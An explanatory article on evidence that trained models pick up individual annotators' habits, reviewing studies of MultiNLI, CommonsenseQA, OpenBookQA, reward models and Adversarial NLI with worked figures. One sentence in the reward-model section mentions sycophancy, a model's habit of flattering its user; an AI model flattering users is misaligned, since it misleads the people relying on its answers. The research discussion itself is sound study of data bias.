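# Evidence that trained models learn individual annotators' idiosyncrasies

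## How annotated data is made, and how a model can pick up on the annotator

A supervised machine-learning model learns a task from examples written or labeled by people called annotators, such as questions paired with answers, comments marked as hateful or harmless, or chatbot responses ranked from better to worse. Annotators differ in how they write and what they prefer, though most datasets are built on the assumption that any competent person would have produced much the same data. Since 2019, several experiments have found that models learn some of these differences. A model can often identify which annotator produced an example. Models also often predict more accurately when given the annotator's identity, and less accurately on examples from people who contributed nothing to their training data.

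### Writing, labelling and comparing

How much an annotator influences the data depends on the task. In some tasks, annotators write the text themselves. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes one such dataset, MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs. Each worker was shown a sentence, the premise, and asked to write three new sentences, the hypotheses. If the premise was true, one hypothesis had to be true (entailment), one had to be false (contradiction), and one could be either true or false (neutral). A model is then given a pair and has to name the relation, a task known as natural language inference. Workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a requested relation, so that relation serves as the label.

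Other annotators only label examples and write none of the text. For the MultiNLI pairs set aside for development and testing, four more workers read each finished pair and picked one of the three relations. They disagreed with the writer fairly often; an individual label matched the writer's intended one in 85.2% of cases.

In the third job, which is part of training chatbots, a rater reads several responses that a model gave to the same prompt and either picks the best or scores each one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says developers usually train on rankings and keep scores as supplementary information. One team may do all of this work. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model for following instructions, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote some of the prompts, wrote example answers and ranked the outputs (*Training language models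 to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

Many datasets store an annotator ID with each example, an arbitrary code that shows which person produced it but gives no other information about them, such as age or nationality. Williams and colleagues had no identifying details about their 387 workers, but a code is enough to group examples by person. The code is often lost before training because developers merge several people's labels into one majority label. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes a gradual move away from this practice, towards models that predict the labels of individual annotators or groups, or the whole spread of labels.

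The number of annotators in a dataset can be misleading, because a few people tend to do most of the work. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) found that five of the 132 writers of CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, wrote about 70% of its 11,096 questions. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one of the 84 writers wrote 24%. Pure labelling has the same skew. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a project that labelled Icelandic blog comments, volunteers gave a mean of 113.7 annotations and a median of 27.5.

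*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, a stable tendency of the annotator, and momentary noise such as tiredness, which can make the same person label the same item differently on two occasions. Here, an idiosyncrasy is a stable tendency in one person's writing or judgements that differs from other people's and recurs across items. A model can carry such a tendency over to new items, which it can't do with momentary noise.

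### Artefacts

Some regularities in annotated data let a model predict the right label without doing the task. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave the standard demonstration in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They trained a simple text classifier on SNLI, the predecessor of MultiNLI, and gave it only the hypotheses. Judging whether a hypothesis contradicts a premise requires seeing the premise, so the classifier should have done no better than always choosing the most frequent label, which is right 34.3% of the time. Instead, it was right 67.0% of the time. On MultiNLI it reached about 53%, against a baseline of about 35%.

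The workers' shortcuts explain the result. One premise describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks while talking to two men on a loading dock. For the contradiction, the worker wrote that she is *not* taking money for her sticks. For the neutral sentence, the worker added a purpose (she wants to provide for her family), and for the entailed sentence, the worker dropped the detail and mentioned at least three people. Across the dataset, words such as "nobody" and "never" are signs of contradiction, and long hypotheses tend to be neutral. A classifier can learn to label sentences from these cues instead of from their meaning.

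Such a pattern is an artefact, meaning that it predicts the label because of how the data was collected, not because of the task. Not all artefacts come from individuals. Gururangan and colleagues traced some to an example in the instructions, seen by every worker, that turns a sentence about two dogs in a field into one about animals outdoors. An individual's habit becomes an artefact when it correlates with the labels. Suppose one prolific writer of quiz questions nearly always makes the correct option the longest. A model can then score well on that writer's questions by choosing the longest option, but this method fails on everyone else's.

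### When a model can use one person's habits

To exploit that trick selectively, the model needs some sign of whose question it is looking at. Write x for the input and z for the annotator. For a model that does not receive z, the best available prediction is an average over the people who might have been responsible:

p(label | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(label | x, z)

Here p(label | x, z) is the probability that annotator z gives this label to x, so it reflects the annotator's personal habits. The weight p(z | x) is the probability, given only the input, that z was the annotator. If x carries no information about z, each annotator's weight is their share of the data for every input, and the model can learn only the annotators' average habit.

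In a hypothetical example, two raters each compare half of the response pairs in a dataset. Rater A picks the longer response 90% of the time, and rater B picks it 30% of the time. If the input contains no information about the rater, the model learns a rate of 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%, which matches neither rater. If the input indicates with 95% probability that A is the rater, the model learns 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87%, which is close to A's rate. If it indicates with the same probability that B is the rater, the model learns 33%.

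| What the model has to go on | Predicted chance that the rater picks the longer response | Choices guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rater | 60% for everyone | 60% |
| Clues that are 95% reliable | 87% or 33% | 77% |
| The annotator ID | 90% for A, 30% for B | 80% |

With good clues in the input, then, the model gets most of the benefit of the ID without receiving it. But the same clues can make it less accurate on a rater who wasn't in the training data. Rater C, who is new to the model, writes like B but prefers long responses as strongly as A does. The model predicts from C's writing that C will prefer the shorter response, and is right 10% of the time. A model with no clues would have been right 90% of the time.

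If A does 90% of the rating, the model learns 84% even when the input doesn't reveal who the annotator is. Its predictions are then close to A's habits because A rated most of the data, not because the model recognised A.

People who write the examples are the easiest to identify, because x contains their own vocabulary, punctuation and favourite constructions. Geva and colleagues warned that a neural model can pick up on a writer's language patterns when these correlate with the labels, in which case testing it on the same writers overstates its ability. People who label someone else's text don't leave these traces in x. If items are assigned to them at random, p(z | x) is each person's share of the work. Assignment is not always random. The Icelandic volunteers dropped out as the sequence of tasks went on, so in that dataset the task gives some information about who did the labelling.

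### Reward models and the PRISM dataset

For raters of chatbot responses, the answer depends on who wrote the prompt. Their judgements train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce responses with high rewards, so whatever the reward model has absorbed from its raters can pass into the chatbot. To make one, they typically take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a score. Nobody observes the "true" reward, so training relies on a formula that links rewards to choices, the Bradley-Terry model. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it out, the probability that a rater prefers response y to response y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

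p(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response whose reward is one point higher than the other's has a 73% chance. Training finds the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every reward does not change these probabilities, so scores can show whether a rater is generous or harsh in general, but comparisons cannot.

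The formula has no term for the rater. In the example above, A's choices imply that the longer response is worth 2.2 points more than the shorter one, and B's imply that it is worth 0.8 points less. A reward model trained on both, without information about which rater made each choice, scores the longer response 0.4 points higher. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity "hidden context", which is information that affects the choice but isn't given to the model. They proved that, in an idealised setting with unlimited data, such training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one. Their analysis draws the rater independently of the responses, so it covers the case where x reveals nothing about the rater.

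That assumption is doubtful when raters write their own prompts, which is common. The crowdworkers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) typed a message, saw two responses and chose one to continue with. The later turns of such a conversation contain the rater's own sentences and a record of the rater's earlier choices. Lambert lists as an open question whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the responses. He is worried about sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its user, but separating the jobs would also remove the rater's text from the input.

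PRISM, a public dataset that several of the reward-model experiments use, has this design. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each to have six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two on personal values and two on a controversial subject. The participant wrote an opening prompt, read up to four responses from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show the number. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, and the participant rated two more responses at every turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 68,371 scored responses. Each score links to a pseudonymous ID that stays the same across all of a participant's conversations.

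PRISM offers some evidence on both parts of the mixture formula. Personal background partly predicts the topic of a prompt. For example, older participants asked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary participants asked more about gender. But only 11% of the regression coefficients linking identity to topic were significant, and most clusters of similar prompts came from a demographically mixed set of people. Participants' messages average 13 words, so one prompt probably narrows down the rater only a little, though the topic results don't measure how much a rater's style reveals. People who had asked almost the same question still differed in which responses they preferred, so p(label | x, z) does vary with z when x stays fixed.

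Even a weak clue may matter. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM-X*, a follow-up with 530 of the original participants, that a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences may personalise to some extent, because different users ask different things and the model can learn which responses suit which prompts. Six conversations per person is little material for learning anyone's habits, however. The newer Community Alignment dataset, described by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, has many conversations per annotator by design. It also has more than 2,500 prompts on which at least ten people judged the same responses, so a model cannot work out from the shared text which of them is judging.

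### The standard tests

Most experiments on the subject use one or more of the tests that Geva and colleagues ran together in 2019. The simplest is to add the annotator ID to the input and see whether accuracy rises. A rise means that annotators differ in ways that affect the label, and that the rest of the input did not already reveal those differences. A small rise may mean that the annotators are alike, or that the text already identifies them so well that the ID adds little, as in the step from 77% to 80% in the table.

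Researchers can also train a model to predict the annotator's ID from an example. This measures how much the example reveals about the annotator, but it does not show that a model trained on the labels uses that information.

The remaining test measures accuracy on people who supplied no training data. An ordinary instance split divides a dataset by item, so the test texts are new but come from people who also supplied training data. An annotator-disjoint split puts all of a person's examples in either training or test. If accuracy is lower on the annotator-disjoint split, the model was probably relying on the habits of people it had seen, unless the new people's items are harder. The result also depends on which people the split separates. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by the ID of the customer who submitted them, which separates the people who wrote the prompts but not the contractors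 who ranked the responses.

The mixture formula describes the predictions that training rewards, but not how a model arrives at them. A model could reach the 87% by first working out that A is rating, or by directly associating a turn of phrase with long responses. So when a model does better on people it has seen, it may have only fitted artefacts that came with their examples, or it may have learned, in part, to represent the person.

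## Recognising who wrote a question: the 2019 study of three datasets

Geva and colleagues ran their tests on three English datasets whose annotators write full sentences and for which they could obtain annotator IDs.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | What a writer produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | Hypotheses to fit a premise and a requested relation |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | Everyday-knowledge questions with five options |
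| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | School-science questions with four options |

Every experiment used BERT-base, a language model that Google released in 2018. It is tiny by present standards, so the accuracies below are out of date, but the differences between conditions still matter. To adapt BERT to each task, Geva and colleagues added a single layer on top and trained the model for three passes over the data.

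How people wrote the questions affects how to read the results. To build OpenBookQA, Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (*Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, 2018) showed each worker a random fact from a list of 1,326, such as that metals conduct electricity. The worker thought of a second, everyday fact, combined the two into a question, and wrote one correct and three wrong answers. The worker then had to edit the question until two simple programs, one using text retrieval and the other word association, both failed to answer it. A question entered the dataset only if at least four out of five other workers got it right.

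For *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) gave each worker a concept, such as "river", and three related ones, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". The worker wrote three questions about the first concept, each with a different related concept as its answer, and added two more wrong options to every question. The questions in a set therefore share an author, a subject and three of their five answer options.

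### Adding the writer's ID

Geva and colleagues tested whether a model is more accurate when given the writer's ID. They trained one BERT model on examples with the ID added as text at the start and another on the original examples, then compared their accuracy on development data that neither had seen in training.

| Dataset | Without ID | With ID | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% | 4.2 points | 0.018 |
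| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% | 1.7 points | 0.12 |
| MultiNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% | 1.6 points | 0.0000005 |

The p-value is the probability of a gain at least this large if the ID made no difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the gains on OpenBookQA and MultiNLI are significant. MultiNLI has the smallest gain but by far the lowest p-value, because it has much more data. Its gain of 1.6 points on roughly 9,800 development pairs is about 160 extra correct answers, while OpenBookQA's gain of 4.2 points on 500 development questions is 21.

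These p-values account only for chance in which questions were in the development set. Training is also random, and two runs on identical data can differ by several points on datasets this small. Geva and colleagues repeated their later experiments for that reason, but they report no repeats for this one. The OpenBookQA gain could well be two points or six on another run.

Where there is a gain, it can't come from the ID alone. MultiNLI's writers each wrote one hypothesis per label, so knowing the writer gives almost no information about the label. OpenBookQA's writers put the correct option first in 69% of questions, which would have given answers away, but Mihaylov and colleagues removed this pattern by shuffling the options. The gain therefore comes from an interaction between the ID and the text, in which the same wording points to one answer when one person writes it and to a different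 answer when someone else does. In the mixture formula, this interaction is the dependence of p(label | x, z) on z.

### Recognising the writer

Geva and colleagues then tested whether a model could identify an example's writer from its text. They trained BERT to predict the writer instead of the answer, with six options: the dataset's five most productive writers, and "other" for everyone else. They scored it separately for each writer with F1, which combines precision (the share of examples attributed to a writer that are really that person's) and recall (the share of that person's examples that the model finds). A perfect score is 1.

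On CommonsenseQA, BERT's scores for recognising the five writers ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. Its score for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA was 0.8. On MultiNLI, every score was below 0.5. In general, BERT was better at recognising people who had written more.

Always guessing the same writer also earns some F1, with higher scores for more prolific writers. If a writer's share of the data is s, this strategy scores 2s/(1 + s), or 0.39 for the OpenBookQA writer. For MultiNLI's most productive writer, who wrote 9.6% of the examples, it scores 0.18. So a score under 0.5 on MultiNLI means that the text doesn't identify its writers reliably, though it may still carry some trace of them.

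The high scores on CommonsenseQA may partly reflect subject matter. In the dataset's main split, Talmor and colleagues assigned questions to training or development at random, with 80% going to training. If all three questions in a set passed quality checks, a question in development has a 96% chance of having at least one of the other two in training. BERT could then attribute a question about rivers and waterfalls to the right person because it had seen that person's other river question, without learning anything about how the person writes.

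OpenBookQA is better evidence of personal style because its workers received their facts at random, so the topic of a question gives little indication of who wrote it. BERT still recognised the main writer most of the time. In MultiNLI, no premise appears in both the training and development data, so BERT could not match writers by their set of topics there either, and its scores were low.

One question or hypothesis is a small sample of a person's writing, and annotators are much easier to recognise from a larger sample. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained classifiers to tell four annotators apart by their labels and explanations. Accuracy was 57.3% when the classifier saw one label with its explanation, and 96.4% when it saw 50 such pairs from the same person.

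### Holding writers out of training

Geva and colleagues then measured accuracy on examples written by people whose work was absent from training. For each dataset, they made five annotator-disjoint splits that each held out one of the most productive writers, and five more that each held out a group of five people who had written little. They compared every split with a random one of the same size, so the amount of training data was equal and only the overlap in writers differed. They ran each comparison three times, or nine times for the small groups in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, where results varied most.

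The table gives accuracy on the held-out writers minus accuracy on the random split, in percentage points, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Dataset | One productive writer held out | Five occasional writers held out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −0.9 ± 2.7; −13.5 ± 1.7; −5.8 ± 0.7; +8.2 ± 5.2; +3.1 ± 1.1 | −14.7 ± 6.2; −19.4 ± 8.5; −12.4 ± 5.5; −13.7 ± 8.5; −23.3 ± 7.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | +4.2 ± 0.7; +7.7 ± 1.9; −2.8 ± 1.3; −3.8 ± 0.9; +1.6 ± 2.7 | −9.5 ± 8.3; +6.5 ± 7.0; −6.1 ± 8.5; +1.6 ± 10.8; +1.8 ± 10.5 |
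| MultiNLI | −2.5 ± 0.5; −3.0 ± 0.6; +2.9 ± 0.2; +0.8 ± 0.7; +4.6 ± 0.2 | +2.5 ± 0.8; −1.1 ± 0.9; −4.6 ± 0.8; −1.5 ± 0.2; +0.5 ± 0.2 |

The occasional writers of OpenBookQA stand out because accuracy fell for all five groups of them, by 17 points on average. The figures for individual groups are rough, because these people wrote so few questions. The group with the largest drop, 23 points, contributed about 44 questions, so the drop amounts to roughly ten more wrong answers. Still, every group lost at least 12 points.

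The other results were less consistent. For CommonsenseQA's occasional writers, four of the five differences are smaller than their standard deviations. MultiNLI's figures are much steadier because its test sets contain thousands of examples, but they go in both directions. With productive writers held out, accuracy fell in only seven of the fifteen splits.

### Hard questions or unfamiliar writers

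It may seem odd that a model could do better on someone it has never seen. The likely reason is that some people write easier questions than others. Each figure in the table mixes two things:

difference = (how much easier this writer's questions are than average) − (how much accuracy the model loses because the writer is new to it)

If an annotator writes hard questions, the figure will be negative even if the model's unfamiliarity with that annotator doesn't hurt its performance, while easy questions can hide a large drop caused by unfamiliarity.

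Geva and colleagues tested whether the model did worse on a held-out writer's questions because they were hard or because the writer's habits were unfamiliar. They took each split that held out one productive writer, moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that writer's examples into training, and deleted the same number of other examples to keep the training set the same size. Accuracy on the writer's remaining examples should rise quickly if the habits were unfamiliar, but barely improve if the questions were simply hard.

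On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five writers. For the fifth most productive writer of OpenBookQA, a tenth of the examples is only about 36 questions. Holding out the main writer had lowered accuracy by just 0.9 points, yet accuracy on this person's questions rose like the others'. The questions must therefore have been easy for a model trained on the writer's examples, and this had hidden the effect of the model's unfamiliarity with the writer.

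The design of CommonsenseQA may also have hidden some of the drop in accuracy on unseen annotators. Talmor and colleagues found that trained models scored about five points lower on a random split than on a split where no question concept appeared on both sides. They suspected that models had memorised links such as river and waterfall, and then got a companion question wrong when its answer was the bridge. An annotator-disjoint split keeps most companions on the same side, because one person wrote all three questions in a set. Models tested on held-out writers therefore had an advantage over those tested on the random split that was unrelated to the writers' habits. The same effect should have limited the later rise in accuracy, since moving a writer's examples into training also moves companions of the remaining test questions there, but accuracy still rose.

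On MultiNLI, moving examples made almost no difference, even though a tenth of the top writer's output is nearly 3,900 examples. Geva and colleagues concluded that the variation in results mostly reflects how difficult each person's examples are. They suggested that the model is more robust on this dataset because it is large and the work is spread more evenly across writers.

The ID may have helped on MultiNLI because its writers differ in ways that affect the label, but their sentences rarely reveal who they are. The ID would then supply information that the text lacks. Extra examples from one writer would only shift the average slightly, because the model couldn't tell when that writer's habits apply. This explanation fits both results, and the low recognition scores also support it.

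Geva and colleagues ran this control only on the most productive writers, not on the groups of occasional writers, where OpenBookQA's largest drops occurred. People who wrote only a handful of questions had less practice, so their questions might have been harder or stranger, and that could account for some of the 17 points.

Geva and colleagues recommended testing models on new annotators while a dataset is still growing, and using different annotators for the training and test sets. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) adopted a version of this, with a group of annotators whose work appears only in its test set.

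### Whether the model uses what it could recover

The recognition scores come from a separate BERT that identified the writers. A BERT trained only to answer questions may not use most of the same clues, so the scores may not support the interpretation in the study's introduction that the model captures information about the annotator.

The experiment with moved examples comes closer, because the model was trained only on the task. Training on a few dozen of one person's questions helped it answer other questions by the same person. But the model could have improved without distinguishing that person from anyone else. For example, if the writer usually makes the longest option correct, a model that slightly favours long options on every question will do better on that writer's questions and hardly worse on the rest.

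The small numbers make this less plausible as a full explanation. Thirty-six questions are about 0.7% of OpenBookQA's training set in that split. If nothing in a question hinted at its writer, the writer's habits would get only that much weight in the average, and it's hard to see how that could add ten points or more. However, a small shift can still change the answer when the model scores the top options almost equally, and a model with about 50% accuracy presumably does so quite often. Accuracy on the other writers' questions before and after the move would help to settle this, because if the model applied the new habit to everyone's questions, some of its answers to those should have changed too. Geva and colleagues report accuracy only for the writer concerned.

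A more direct method is to remove a clue from the text and see whether the prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, did this for patterns found across MultiNLI. They used a language model to propose surface patterns, such as a negation in the hypothesis, and kept ten that reliably predicted a label. Another language model then edited each pattern out of sample sentence pairs while preserving the relation between the sentences. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell far enough, they counted the classifier as dependent on the pattern.

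BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns. RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, depended on six. One pattern, which combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, multiplied the odds of its label by ten, yet neither model depended on it. So a clue can be strong in the data without detectably affecting a model's predictions, and the same might be true of clues to a writer's identity. The method would be hard to apply to writers, however, because each pattern has to be a rule that a computer can check as true or false, and Ravuru and Srivastava list style among the things that such rules can't capture.

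### Patterns copied from the instructions

The instructions given to question writers usually include a few sample questions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), which Geva co-wrote, argued that writers copy these samples. The 2019 study had examined whether models learn the task or the annotator, and the 2022 paper added the possibility that they learn the dataset creators' instructions.

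Parmar and colleagues examined the instructions for 14 language-understanding benchmarks, most of them for question answering. These did not include any of the three datasets in the 2019 study. For each benchmark, the researchers read the sample questions in the instructions and found the most frequent pattern of two or more words, treating close variants as the same. They then searched the finished dataset for that pattern.

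| Benchmark | Pattern | Share of sample questions in the instructions | Share of questions in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO, event duration | "How long did / was / does ..." | 100% | 87.6% |
| DROP | "How many yards / points / field goals ..." | 70% | 62.5% |
| Quoref | "What is the (full / first / last) name ..." | 36.4% | 60% |
| HybridQA | "Which is / was / did ..." | 29.4% | 15.1% |
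| Average over all benchmarks | | 72.7% | 62% |

The training sets were similar, averaging 59%. In five of the benchmarks, including Quoref, the pattern was more common in the finished data than in the instructions. These five also had fairly long lists of sample questions, so adding samples doesn't necessarily eliminate the copying.

Parmar and colleagues ran a small survey to check whether the sample questions were simply typical of the task. Ten graduate students wrote questions for two of the tasks, with or without samples to look at. With samples, 68% of the duration questions used "how long", compared with 38% without, so the wording is partly typical of the task, but the samples nearly doubled its frequency. For Quoref's task, "what is the name" rose from 8% of questions without samples to 32% with them. Samples also reduced the number of patterns the students used, from ten to four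 for duration and from nine to five for Quoref.

For seven of the benchmarks, Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions that contained the pattern. Base-sized models, mostly Google's T5, averaged 55.9 out of 100 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on those without it. The gap was widest on DROP, at 75.7 against 31.8. When they trained on all of DROP's questions, the model scored slightly higher on those without the pattern, 78.9 against 76. The earlier gap on DROP therefore came from the model's lack of practice with those questions, not from their being inherently harder.

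Training on all the questions shrank the average gap to four points (56.4 versus 52.4). Leaving out DROP, which Parmar and colleagues didn't test at the larger size, the gap was about five points for the smaller T5 and 1.4 for the larger one. But another model, BART, had a gap of about five points at both sizes, so using a larger model doesn't reliably shrink the gap. Some of the remaining gap may also exist because some questions are simply harder, since they had no equivalent of the 2019 experiment with moved examples.

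### What shared instructions can and cannot explain

Instructions are a good explanation for habits that all the writers of a dataset share. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, provide evidence from natural language inference, which Parmar and colleagues didn't study. They hired 19 professional annotators to write sentence pairs under five sets of rules, producing 8,500 training examples with each. When the annotators followed MultiNLI's procedure, their data had much the same associations between words and labels as MultiNLI, although the writers and source texts were different. When they instead edited a pre-filled sentence, the strong link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared. Since many annotators worked under more than one set of rules, that link is unlikely to be a matter of personal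 style.

The same person's style can also change from one request to the next. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, studied a dataset in which each worker read the first four sentences of a story and wrote both a sensible ending and an incoherent one. Given a single ending without the story, a simple classifier identified which kind it was 64.5% of the time, against 50% by chance, using features such as length and short sequences of words and letters. Differences between people can't explain this result, because each worker wrote both kinds of ending. A person's apparent style in a dataset is therefore partly a response to the assignment.

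The 2019 results on individual writers are much harder to explain in this way. If everyone copies a pattern from the same page to the same extent, a model can't use it to identify who wrote a question, and adding the writer's ID can't make the pattern more useful. A shared pattern should also make annotator-disjoint splits easier, since the held-out writers read the same instructions and will have picked it up too. So the drops on OpenBookQA occurred despite whatever its writers had in common. The 10 to 20 points that the model gained from a few of a writer's own questions are the hardest to attribute to shared instructions, because the training set was already full of questions by other people who had read the same instructions.

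Instructions could still have contributed in two ways. First, people may copy from them to different degrees. About 60% of Quoref's questions follow the dominant pattern, but every writer may use it 60% of the time, or some may use it constantly and others never. In the second case, the pattern would help to identify the writer even though it came from the instructions. Parmar and colleagues counted patterns across whole datasets, not for each writer, so their figures fit either possibility.

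The other way is that writers may have read different instructions. Williams and colleagues adapted MultiNLI's instructions to the source of the premise and gave each source its own sample sentences. Writers of the part of the dataset that Geva and colleagues used worked from three versions, for non-fiction, fiction and telephone conversations. If some people worked mainly on fiction and others mainly on telephone conversations, a writer's ID would partly indicate which version they had read. That could explain a little of MultiNLI's 1.6-point gain, though the source is usually clear from the premise alone.

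The two kinds of bias also call for different precautions. Keeping the test set's writers out of training exposes individual habits, but it does nothing about patterns from the instructions, because new writers who read the same examples will copy those patterns too. Parmar and colleagues suggested showing each annotator a different random selection of examples from a growing pool, which should break up the shared patterns. But if annotators still copy the examples they see, and each keeps the same selection throughout, each could develop a separate set of patterns, which an annotator ID would help a model exploit.

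## Tests on unseen writers, and training that hides the annotator

Researchers have tried two precautions against models that depend on particular annotators. They reserve some writers for the test set, so that familiarity with those writers' habits can't raise the score, or they train the model to remove information about the annotator from its internal features. If either precaution changes a model's accuracy, the identity of the annotators probably mattered.

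### How writers produced Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues followed the advice of Geva and colleagues by reserving a group of "exclusive" workers for the test set of *Adversarial NLI*. They wanted to avoid fitting particular people's writing styles and to find out how much individual bias the rest of the data contained.

The task is natural language inference, as in MultiNLI, but the workers had to write examples that a model would misclassify. Each worker received a short passage and a relation, and wrote a hypothesis meant to stand in that relation to the passage. After each attempt, the worker saw the model's probability for each relation. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten times in later rounds. If it was wrong, two other people checked the example, and a third settled any disagreement. Examples that the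 model classified correctly went only into the training set, so the test set contains only verified examples that it misclassified.

In the first of three rounds, the opponent was BERT-Large, a bigger version of the model in the 2019 study, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. In the second and third, it was a set of RoBERTa models also trained on data from the earlier rounds. The first round supplied 16,946 training examples and 1,000 test examples, the second 45,460 and 1,000, and the third 100,459 and 1,200.

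This procedure might encourage personal habits more than ordinary writing tasks do. Workers earned a bonus for each verified example that fooled the model, so anyone who found a trick that worked had a reason to repeat it.

### Accuracy on the exclusive writers

The table compares accuracy on the whole test set with accuracy on the part the exclusive writers wrote. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset converted into sentence pairs, and XLNet is another language model of the same period.

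| Model | Training data | Whole test set | Exclusive writers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI and MultiNLI | 19.8% | 19.9% | +0.1 |
| BERT | The same, plus round 1 | 35.0% | 34.2% | −0.8 |
| BERT | The same, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 44.6% | 43.2% | −1.4 |
| BERT | The same, plus all three rounds | 50.5% | 46.3% | −4.2 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER | 32.8% | 33.7% | +0.9 |
| RoBERTa | The same, plus round 1 | 35.8% | 36.8% | +1.0 |
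| RoBERTa | The same, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 43.7% | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| RoBERTa | The same, plus all three rounds | 53.7% | 49.7% | −4.0 |
| XLNet | All of the above | 55.1% | 52.0% | −3.1 |

Before training on any of the new data, the models did no worse on the exclusive writers than on the whole set. A gap appeared as the other writers' examples were added to training, and it was widest after the third round, which supplied 62% of those examples. Over the three rounds, BERT gained 30.7 points on the whole set and 26.4 on the exclusive writers, so most of the gain carried over to new writers, but about a seventh did not.

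The final RoBERTa's gap may be larger than the table shows. Its scores on the three rounds were 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%, which average 55.0% when weighted by the number of test examples, but the published total is 53.7%. If 55.0% is right, the gap is 5.3 points.

All these differences also understate the gap between seen and unseen writers, because the whole test set includes the exclusive writers' examples. If those examples make up a share e of the test set, BERT's accuracy is 4.2/(1 − e) points higher on everyone else's examples than on theirs, which is 5.6 points if e is a quarter and 8.4 if it is a half.

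Nie and colleagues don't report e, which also makes it hard to rule out chance. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time if the exclusive writers wrote a quarter of the test examples, but about 11% of the time if they wrote a tenth. Both figures treat every example as independent, and the uncertainty is greater if a few people wrote most of the exclusive part. Anyone could check this in the released files, which mark the writers who contributed nothing to training, as Potts (2020) explains in a notebook for a Stanford course.

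### Whether the exclusive examples were simply harder

Later rounds were harder for the trained models, so the gap could have arisen because the exclusive writers worked mostly on those rounds. The scores of the first BERT make it possible to estimate whether they did. This model was the opponent in round 1, and the test set contains only examples that fooled the opponent, so it scores exactly zero on that round. On rounds 2 and 3 it scores 28.9% and 28.8%. If s is the share of the exclusive examples that come from round 1, then:

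(1 − s) × 28.85% ≈ 19.9%, so s ≈ 31%

Round 1 makes up the same share of the whole test set (1,000 of 3,200 examples). This calculation can't show how the remaining 69% divides between rounds 2 and 3, so take the worst case, in which all of it comes from round 3. The fully trained BERT scores 57.2% on round 1 and 46.1% on round 3, and its expected accuracy on the exclusive writers would be:

0.31 × 57.2% + 0.69 × 46.1% ≈ 49.5%

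Its actual accuracy was 46.3%. The mix of rounds can therefore account for at most one point of the 4.2-point gap.

The estimate assumes that, within rounds 2 and 3, the exclusive writers' examples were about as hard for the first BERT as other people's. RoBERTa offers a partial check because it doesn't score zero on round 1. When trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, it scored 47.6% on round 1, 25.4% on round 2, 22.1% on round 3 and 31.4% on the exclusive writers. These scores put s, the share of the exclusive writers' examples that came from round 1, between 27% and 36%. The mix of rounds alone could explain BERT's 46.3% only if s were about 2%. In that case, this RoBERTa should have scored no more than 26% on the exclusive writers, and the first BERT should have scored about 28%, but it scored 19.9%.

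The exclusive examples could still be harder in a way that shows up only after training. The first BERT scored below the 33% expected from guessing, because the writers had chosen their examples to fool models like it. Scores that low may not distinguish hard examples from moderately hard ones. Moving some of the exclusive writers' examples into training, as in the 2019 study, would help settle this.

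Familiarity with the passages is another possible cause. The workers averaged about 16 examples per passage, and Nie and colleagues don't say whether the exclusive writers worked on the same passages as everyone else. If the exclusive writers mostly had different passages, a model could have become familiar with those in the rest of the test set during training, and this advantage would also have grown with each round.

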